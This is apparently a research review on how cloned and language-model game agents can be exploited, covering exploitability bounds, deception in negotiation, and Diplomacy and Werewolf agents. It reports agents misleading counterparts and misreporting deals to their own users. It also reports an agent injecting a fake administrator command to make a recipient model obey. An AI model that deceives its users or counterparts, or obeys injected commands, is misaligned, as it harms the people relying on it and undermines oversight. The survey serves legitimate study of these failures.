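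Tang and colleagues prove that this can happen on a large scale. In their game of H steps, the clones behave exactly like the experts in every situation the experts visit, yet the regret gap is H − 2. Both players always receive the same reward in that game, so the deviation helps them both. The example shows that the clones' plan is unstable, but not that the deviation hurts anyone. In the game with Austria and Italy, by contrast, the deviation makes Italy lose everything.

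### Is a false message a deviation?

The theorems do not mention messages, but one can interpret Russia's false thanks to England as a deviation of this kind. If the situation includes the conversation so far, Russia departs from normal play by thanking England for an agreement that doesn't exist, which puts England's clone in a situation that the records hardly cover. Attacking Italy doesn't help the attacker when an expert plays Italy, and false thanks don't help the sender when the recipient is a person who knows what they agreed to, but both can help against a clone.

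The comparison is imperfect, because Italy's clone has no relevant training examples, so its response to an attack is arbitrary. England's clone was trained on many messages of thanks that followed real agreements, so its response to false thanks is confident and easy to predict. A false message may therefore be easier to exploit than an entirely new position.

### Covering the missing situations

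Guarantees become possible again if every situation makes up at least a share β of the experts' play. Tang and colleagues also assume that mistakes are recoverable, meaning that no single action changes a player's expected score by more than u if the experts play from then on. The table gives the largest possible regret gap for three methods, omitting constant factors, where ε is the average copying error.

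| Method | What it needs | Largest regret gap |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Records of every situation | εuH/β |
| MALICE | Records of every situation | εuH |
| BLADES | An expert who answers questions | εuH |

The factor 1/β can be very large. In the invented records used earlier, people sent thanks without an agreement in 14 of 10,000 situations, so β is at most 0.0014 and 1/β is at least 700. If a clone gives the move a probability of 0.93 in those 14 situations, when the true probability is 0.05, it is off by 0.88 in each, but this adds only about 0.0012 to its average error across all situations.

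MALICE corrects for this by giving a recorded situation more weight if a deviation would make it more common. Suppose a sender started thanking people whenever there was no agreement. Thanks without an agreement would then make up 70% of situations instead of 0.14%, so MALICE would count errors there 500 times as heavily. The same error would add about 0.62 to the loss, enough to affect training. But the extra weight would apply to only 14 records, and MALICE can't reweight a situation that never occurs in the records.

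BLADES extends DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations a clone reaches. BLADES also plays out the deviations and asks the expert what to do in the situations that follow. In the game with Austria and Italy, asking the expert one question would be enough. For false thanks, we would need to learn how people respond to them, as in the data collection discussed earlier.

MALICE and BLADES have identical bounds, but both depend on an error, ε, that is much harder to keep small than the ε for behavioural cloning. For MALICE and BLADES, ε is the error under the worst deviation, whereas for behavioural cloning it is only the error in the experts' own play.

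Both methods also go through every possible deviation. A deviation assigns an action to each combination of situation and recommendation, so even a game with 10 situations and three actions has 3³⁰ deviations, about 200 trillion. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

### How much data is enough?

If the experts play an equilibrium, none of them can gain by deviating, so the regret gap is what a player can gain by deviating against the clones. Later papers call this exploitability, or the Nash gap.

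Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, work out how it depends on the number of recorded games, N, in two-player zero-sum games. Leaving out a logarithm and a factor for the length of the game, they find that

exploitability ≤ constant × C × √(situations × actions / N).

C measures how much more often a situation can arise when one player switches to a best response to the clones than it did when the experts played each other. Halving the exploitability takes four times as many games. If C doubles, keeping the exploitability the same also takes four times as many. If the best response leads to a situation the experts never reached, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

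Freihaut and colleagues construct a game with infinite C where every method that learns from fixed records produces a highly exploitable strategy, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions change the situation.

Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, prove that a clone can be exploited even when the records cover every deviation that makes sense against the experts. In their game, one player can move both players into a guessing game that favours the opponent. That move is a mistake against an expert, so the experts never make it. A clone of the opponent therefore never learns to play the guessing game, and the move becomes profitable against the clone.

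Austria's attack works the same way, since it makes sense only against a clone.

The same paper proves that, in the worst case, the number of records needed grows at least in proportion to C/ε², where ε is now the target exploitability and C covers best responses to any policy. Behavioural cloning needs at most about C²/ε² records, multiplied by factors for the size of the game. No algorithm can improve on that dependence on ε in the worst case, so a better algorithm can't make up for missing data.

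Methods that question an expert avoid C, but the early ones needed a great many answers. The table shows how many more answers it takes to halve the exploitability.

| Method | Answers needed, in proportion to | Increase when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO, which also needs a procedure for finding best responses | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | 1/ε⁸ | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | 1/ε² | 4 times |

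MURMAIL trains an opponent to steer play toward situations where the clone differs most from the expert, and asks the expert what to do in them. MAIL-WARM first learns how to reach each situation while one player follows the expert's policy, then clones the expert's answers there. The amount of data MAIL-WARM needs still grows with the cube of the number of situations.

### Can a clone generalise to what it has not seen?

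These results assume that situations are unrelated, but a neural network can apply what it learned in one position to a similar one. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures coverage by the features that situations share. The paper tests this in a two-player race on a 3 × 3 grid. With two of three feature sets, the clone fitted its training data perfectly but remained exploitable. With the third, its exploitability fell to zero.

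Good features are hard to find, so Viano and colleagues also built a learner that explores unfamiliar positions and queries an expert about them. They tested it in Connect Four, where the first player can always force a win, and let each learner go first. The clone won none of its games against an opponent trained to beat it and 54% against the weakest opponent. The learner that could query an expert, in this case a perfect solver, won 21% and 97% in the same two tests.

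Generalising helps only if similar situations call for similar actions. False thanks look just like honest thanks, so a clone that generalises from the wording will respond to both in the same way and make the wrong move when the thanks are false.

It is also hard to check in advance whether a set of records is good enough. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which considers a related problem where people also compare recorded games, says that records of equilibrium play alone guarantee nothing and that the learner also needs records of each player deviating. But *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) points out that this requirement is circular, because one has to know the equilibrium to check whether the data cover deviations from it.

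### Games in which copying is safer

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, look for conditions under which a small copying error guarantees low exploitability. Copying the experts exactly is enough if the experts visit every situation, but reproducing only how often each situation occurs is not. In one example, two experts coordinate and average 2/3 of a point per step. Their imitators visit every situation as often as the experts do, but choose mismatched actions and lose a point per step.

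They also prove that computing the lowest exploitability compatible with a given copying error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium, even if the researcher knows the whole game. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding an equilibrium.

A useful bound exists if each expert's policy is the best choice whatever the others do. With n players and average copying error ε, it is

exploitability ≤ 2nε / (1 − γ)²,

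where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. For two players, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.4, on a scale where the largest possible gain is 20.

Diplomacy is not such a game, because the best move nearly always depends on what the neighbours do. For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term δ(ε), which limits how much a player's best response can change when the other players' policies change by ε. The bound becomes

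exploitability ≤ (2nε + δ(ε)) / (1 − γ)².

If δ is 0.05, the bound in the example rises from 0.4 to 5.4. If δ is 2, its maximum, the bound is above 200, which is too large to be informative. Austria's best response switches from peace to attack even though Italy's clone has made no error in any recorded situation, so the bound doesn't help there.

Bergerault and colleagues expect δ to be smaller if players are rewarded for keeping their choices somewhat random, because such players change their responses gradually. The penalty in piKL should have a similar effect, but the bound applies to clones that play as they learned to, not to planners.

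Copying errors can matter even more when a whole population consists of clones. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) studies games with so many players that each one responds only to the crowd. If a single clone joins a crowd of experts, its shortfall grows at most with the square of the game's length, but if everyone is a clone, the upper bound on exploitability grows exponentially with length. Actual exploitability may grow more slowly than this bound.

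### Opponents who adapt

Exploitability measures what one player can gain while the others keep their policies fixed. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, object to this measure because real opponents adapt. They also consider it unrealistic to control every player in order to question the experts, as some of the methods above do.

In one model, a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. For example, rangers choose how to patrol a park, and poachers then choose where to hunt. The rangers try to infer what the poachers want. If they never change their patrols, in some games no number of observations lets them reliably find a good policy. If they vary their patrols to learn more, their shortfall compared with the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds.

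This resembles the earlier idea of choosing messages at random to measure their influence. But the proof assumes a single follower who responds to each policy according to a known formula, whereas a Diplomacy player may also remember being deceived.

### What the theorems leave out

The theory's largest omission is free-form language. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words, so records can't cover every conversation and nobody can question an expert about each one. Most of the theorems also assume that all players see the same situation, whereas Diplomacy players negotiate in private.

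Human players are not in equilibrium, although most of the bounds assume that the experts are. Tang and colleagues' regret gap allows for experts who make mistakes, but it measures only how much worse the clones are than the experts. If a lie works on people, a perfect clone will fall for it too, and the regret gap will still be zero.

The theorems also cover the most damaging opponent possible, who knows exactly how to beat the clone. Cicero's league opponents had little chance to learn how.

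These results cover clones that choose their own actions, while Cicero plans on top of its clone. In the invented game, a planner playing Italy doesn't need records of attacks to choose a response, because it can compare the scores: 4 for defending and 0 for doing nothing. A planner playing Austria does worse if it relies on the clone to forecast Italy's response. If the clone gives both responses equal probability, the planner calculates an expected 6 points from attacking, so it attacks instead of keeping a peace worth 5. A human Italy then defends, and Austria gets 2.

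## Do language-model agents make the same mistake?

Language-model negotiators sometimes act on false messages, but existing tests don't show whether they do so for the same reason as Cicero's clone, which had learned to treat thanks as a sign of agreement. A language model might accept a false message for several other reasons.

A language-model agent starts out as a kind of clone, because developers first train the model to predict the next word of human text, with the same cross-entropy loss as the Diplomacy clones. In ordinary writing too, people mostly thank each other for agreements they have actually made. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to check whether the conversation contains an agreement.

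These additions might correct the mistake or lead to a similar one. *Cooperate to Compete* describes a tension between training a model to be a helpful assistant and asking it to compete, which makes the model especially sensitive to other agents' actions and messages. A model may also have learned to be credulous by copying people who are. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight, and others in which they gave them too little. It is still an open question whether language models do the same. A model that believed lies as often as people do would be imitating them accurately, which Cicero's clone probably did not do.

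A direct test would compare a negotiator's response to false thanks with its response to a plain request, as suggested earlier for Cicero's clone. Nobody seems to have published such a test of language models. The closest work is *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), which uses a language-model judge to flag agents that tell their own user they have confirmed or accepted a deal when the record shows neither. In those cases the agent makes the false claim instead of receiving it. The judge also checks whether an agent's messages to the other side fit the history of offers. That check could flag an agent that had believed false thanks, but it wouldn't show why the agent believed them.

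### Lies about prices

Most tests of credulity use claims that the recipient can't check. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had pairs of agents haggle over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer has a maximum acceptable price and the seller has a minimum. In each of up to six rounds, both agents simultaneously name a price and write a message. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

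The researchers ran 320 negotiations with each of five models, which played both sides. Sometimes both agents knew both limits, and sometimes one or both knew only their own limit and a range for the other's. GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts and rated how honest the informed agent was and how credulous the uninformed one was, each from 0 to 4. A credulity score of 2 means the agent evaluated claims critically, and 3 means it tended to trust them without pushing back.

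The table gives the results when only the seller knew both limits, except in the last column, which shows the buyer's share of the gains from trade when both agents knew them.

| Model | Seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Buyer's share | Buyer's share if both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 70% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 69% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 66% | 53% |
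| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 59% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 58% | 56% |

The sellers rarely lied outright but often misled. One seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The buyers were mildly credulous, yet they got a better deal than the sellers, and a better one than buyers who knew the seller's limit. When only the buyer knew both limits, the seller got the better deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed agent concedes towards the uninformed agent's ambitious price.

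This study shows the symptom in a mild form and doesn't test its cause. A buyer can't look up a seller's costs, so giving the seller's claim some weight can be sensible. England, by contrast, could check its messages and see that it had agreed to nothing. The agents were also more sceptical when neither knew the other's limit. In those negotiations, the four Claude and GPT models had credulity scores between 1.44 and 1.89.

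*PieArena* (2026) uses a judge to look for similar lies, such as citing instructions from a boss who doesn't exist or making false statements about the speaker's own limits. *Verification Required* (2026), a study of persuasion, finds that the models best at persuading others tend to be poor at responding to persuasion. A model that negotiates well may therefore still be easy to mislead.

Training an agent for profit doesn't necessarily make it more sceptical. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for its own share of the gains. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% or 47% of the available gains, depending on the training method, and their honesty scores fell by up to 0.72. With one method, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. As with the cloned cooks, an agent trained against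 a fixed partner learned whatever worked on that partner.

In about ten separate training runs, trained buyers became slightly more credulous, by 0.11 points, in negotiations where neither side knew the other's limit. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, its messages stayed bland while its price demands went past the other side's limit, so a bad deal can result without anyone believing a lie.

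Even accurate information can make the outcome worse. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a similar bargaining game. An equal split of the gains scored 1 and no deal scored 0. Some agents were told only whether a profitable price existed, while others were told both limits exactly. Knowing the exact limits raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. A poor result after an exchange of information is therefore not evidence of deception.

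### Agents that distrust the right player

An agent can also judge another player correctly and fail to act on that judgment. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over projects with five issues each, such as budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wanted no deal. The same five agents played 20 games and scored how much they trusted one another after each game. Only these scores carried over to the next game.

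By the fifth game in the main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. But agents given the scores with no advice on using them did not reach significantly more deals than agents without scores.

In another setting, the researchers gave agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast the same scores with instructions on how to use them. The share of games that ended in a deal rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had formed the scores. The instructions gave no significant gain when the scores were random. They also made little difference to agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, even with real scores.

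The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. Some rejected acceptable deals to hold out for better terms. Others expected the saboteur to block the deal whatever they did, although the other four could have passed it without the saboteur's vote.

This complicates any test of false thanks, although it is neither credulity nor a misread correlation. An agent might correctly state that it made no agreement and still make the move, so researchers would need to record both what it writes about the agreement and what it does.

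Reasoning before answering did help agents with the simpler task of rejecting deals that were worse for them than no deal. Sarker and colleagues counted such deals as invalid, and found that reasoning cut their share from 45.9% to zero for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 67.8% to 14.7% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Cicero's planner gives it similar protection against bad deals.

### Language models in Diplomacy

Cicero needed a planner and models trained specially for the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board in text, so general language models can play and negotiate without special training.

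In one experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. A model playing Turkey had one round of talks to improve these relations, using a method the researchers assigned. They ran 20 trials per method with several models as Turkey, and counted a success when another power stopped labelling Turkey an enemy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time. Lies and sincere apologies both worked markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness.

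The experiment shows that lies can change how a model labels another player. It doesn't show whether the model's moves changed too, or whether the same messages would have worked as well if they had been true. The recipients were all the same small model, Mistral-Small.

In another method, which worked 31% of the time, Turkey inserted a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey. This may be the closest existing parallel to the false thanks, because text that looks like an official command usually comes from somebody with authority. But Mistral-Small may follow any instruction it reads, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

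Promises between language models were also unreliable. A judge model reviewed eight games for each of four models and found that players broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another unit, and 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Players probably broke some of these promises by mistake, because untrained models often wrote invalid support orders. A model that had learned from human play to expect promised support would usually be wrong in these games, even without intentional deception.

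Negotiating can make a strong model play worse. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four-agent Diplomacy with and without negotiation. OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 supply centres without negotiation and 10 with it, while o1-preview fell from 15 to 11. GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 16. The researchers suggest that intense social interaction disrupts the reasoning of models that otherwise plan well.

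These results show worse play, but they don't show that the agents were too trusting. With negotiation, 83% of o1's attacks succeeded, compared with 44% without it, but o1 gave fewer orders. Its messages were also by far the most peaceful of any model's, so it may have passed up chances to expand to stay on good terms with other players.

Duffy and colleagues suspected something similar of o3, a later OpenAI model. On a scale where both models scored about 41, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages (p = 0.021), but by only 0.65 points in games with messages (p = 0.79). All these models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may handle negotiation differently.

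### Going beyond imitation in Werewolf

Another approach is to train a language model for a particular game, often starting from human records and improving on them. Much of this work uses Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves eliminate somebody, and each day the remaining players talk and vote somebody out. The villagers win by voting out the werewolves. Some villagers have special roles, such as the Seer, who can check one player's identity each night.

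Werewolf players routinely lie about their roles, so the records contain many false claims and people's responses to them. A clone of these players is therefore trained on many of the exceptions that the Diplomacy records lacked, but it can still learn habits that fit only some situations. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-agent KTO* that training only by imitation or self-play can make a model rigid. Their example is a model that played well when two players claimed to be the Seer, but much worse when only one did or when more than three did. This example may come closer to the cause than the other studies do, although the researchers didn't test which patterns in the records were responsible.

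Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, divided their agent into three parts:

- The Listener, a language model, summarises each speech and lists what the speaker claimed about each player.
- The Thinker, a separate network, estimates the players' roles and chooses the agent's moves and what it should claim.
- The Presenter, also a language model, turns the Thinker's instructions into a speech.

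The Listener doesn't assess whether a claim is true, so the Thinker receives a lie as a particular player's claim, not as a fact about the game.

The Thinker learned from 18,800 human games and from self-play. Its training loss was

L = α × L(imitation) + L(reinforcement) + β × L(roles),

where α and β are weights. The first term keeps the Thinker close to human play, as the anchor policy does in piKL. The second rewards good results, and the third penalises wrong guesses about hidden roles.

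Adding the Thinker raised prompted GPT-3.5's win rate from 36.7% to 47.4% in one set of about 600 games, and prompted GPT-4's from 37.9% to 41.1% in another. The main experiments don't include a Thinker trained by imitation alone, so they don't show what reinforcement learning added.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, started from a general model, Llama 3 8B, without records of human games. Their method, latent-space policy optimisation, repeats three steps:

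1. The model plays all the roles and proposes several statements at each point in the discussion. A program groups similar statements into a small number of strategies, such as claiming to be the Seer.
2. An algorithm plays this simplified game against itself many times. It keeps track of how much better each strategy would have done than its current policy, and shifts towards the strategies that would have done better.
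3. The researchers train the language model to prefer statements that express the better strategies.

In the first round, werewolves sometimes revealed their role, but they later stopped doing so. Against the final version of the agent, the win rate as werewolves rose from 54% in the first round to 73% in the third, and the win rate as villagers rose from 18% to 27%. The reported uncertainties are 9 to 13 percentage points.

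Villagers also became better at identifying werewolves, with accuracy rising from 59% to 72%. This suggests that training helped them detect false claims, at least from this opponent. But the study measures progress between rounds and against other language-model agents, not against a clone of human Werewolf players.

Ye and colleagues do make that comparison. They first trained a model to imitate 17 expert players, using 331 games in which the experts had also written down their reasoning. This clone then played with a varied group of other models. They labelled individual choices as good or bad, using rules of thumb, the other players' votes and a language model that checked speeches against the facts of the game, and trained the clone to make good choices more often.

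The refined model won an average of 61.0% of its games against a range of models, compared with 54.6% for the clone. It won 58 of 100 games against the clone, a margin that could be due to chance. It also won 12 of 20 games against experienced human players.

In a test with smaller models, the choice of training partners affected win rates. The table gives the averages against the same set of opponents.

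| Training after imitation | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Games with varied models | 53.4% |
| Games with copies of itself | 48.3% |
| Labelled choices from the human records, no new games | 37.4% |

Only the games with varied models improved on the clone. Reusing the human records with good and bad labels made it much worse.

The gain probably came from better play rather than a better sense of who was lying. On 51 human games held out of training, the refined model voted for a werewolf 73.8% of the time as a villager, compared with 71.1% for the clone and 76.7% for people. But the refined model abstained only 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the clone. If the voting percentages count abstentions as wrong, both models were right in about 75% of the votes they cast. The refined model was also no better at working out which side each player was on (78.4%, compared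 with 79.3% for the clone).

### Training a language model to copy a planner

Developers can train a language model to reproduce a planner's choices instead of running the planner during play. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) does this for Diplomacy without talk. Because a player can have up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, the model chooses one unit's order at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen.

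The training data came from games played by DipNet, the imitation agent from 2019. For each position, the researchers ran piKL with DipNet as the anchor and used the results to give each order a value, Q. They then trained the language model to maximise

Σ exp(Q(a)) × log π(a | s).

Plain cloning maximises the same sum without the weights exp(Q(a)). With the weights, an order counts about 2.7 times as much as one whose Q is lower by 1. Q combines the expected score with a term for how likely DipNet was to choose the order, so the target policy stays close to human play.

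In games against a mixed group of agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. Neither used a planner during these games. The researchers estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero.

DipLLM's gain over imitation is harder to determine. Against six copies of DipNet, DipLLM scored 29.4%, while a language model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.8%. But that model also had to choose all its orders at once, whereas DipLLM chose them one unit at a time. Choosing orders one unit at a time raised the score of a model with no fine-tuning from 0.2% to 9.9%, so the difference in training objective explains only part of the gap.

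DipLLM has not faced false messages, because its games had no conversation. If developers trained a model the same way on games with talk, the weights would favour moves that the planner valued highly, even if a message suggested different moves. But a false message that distorted the anchor would also distort the target that the model learned to copy.
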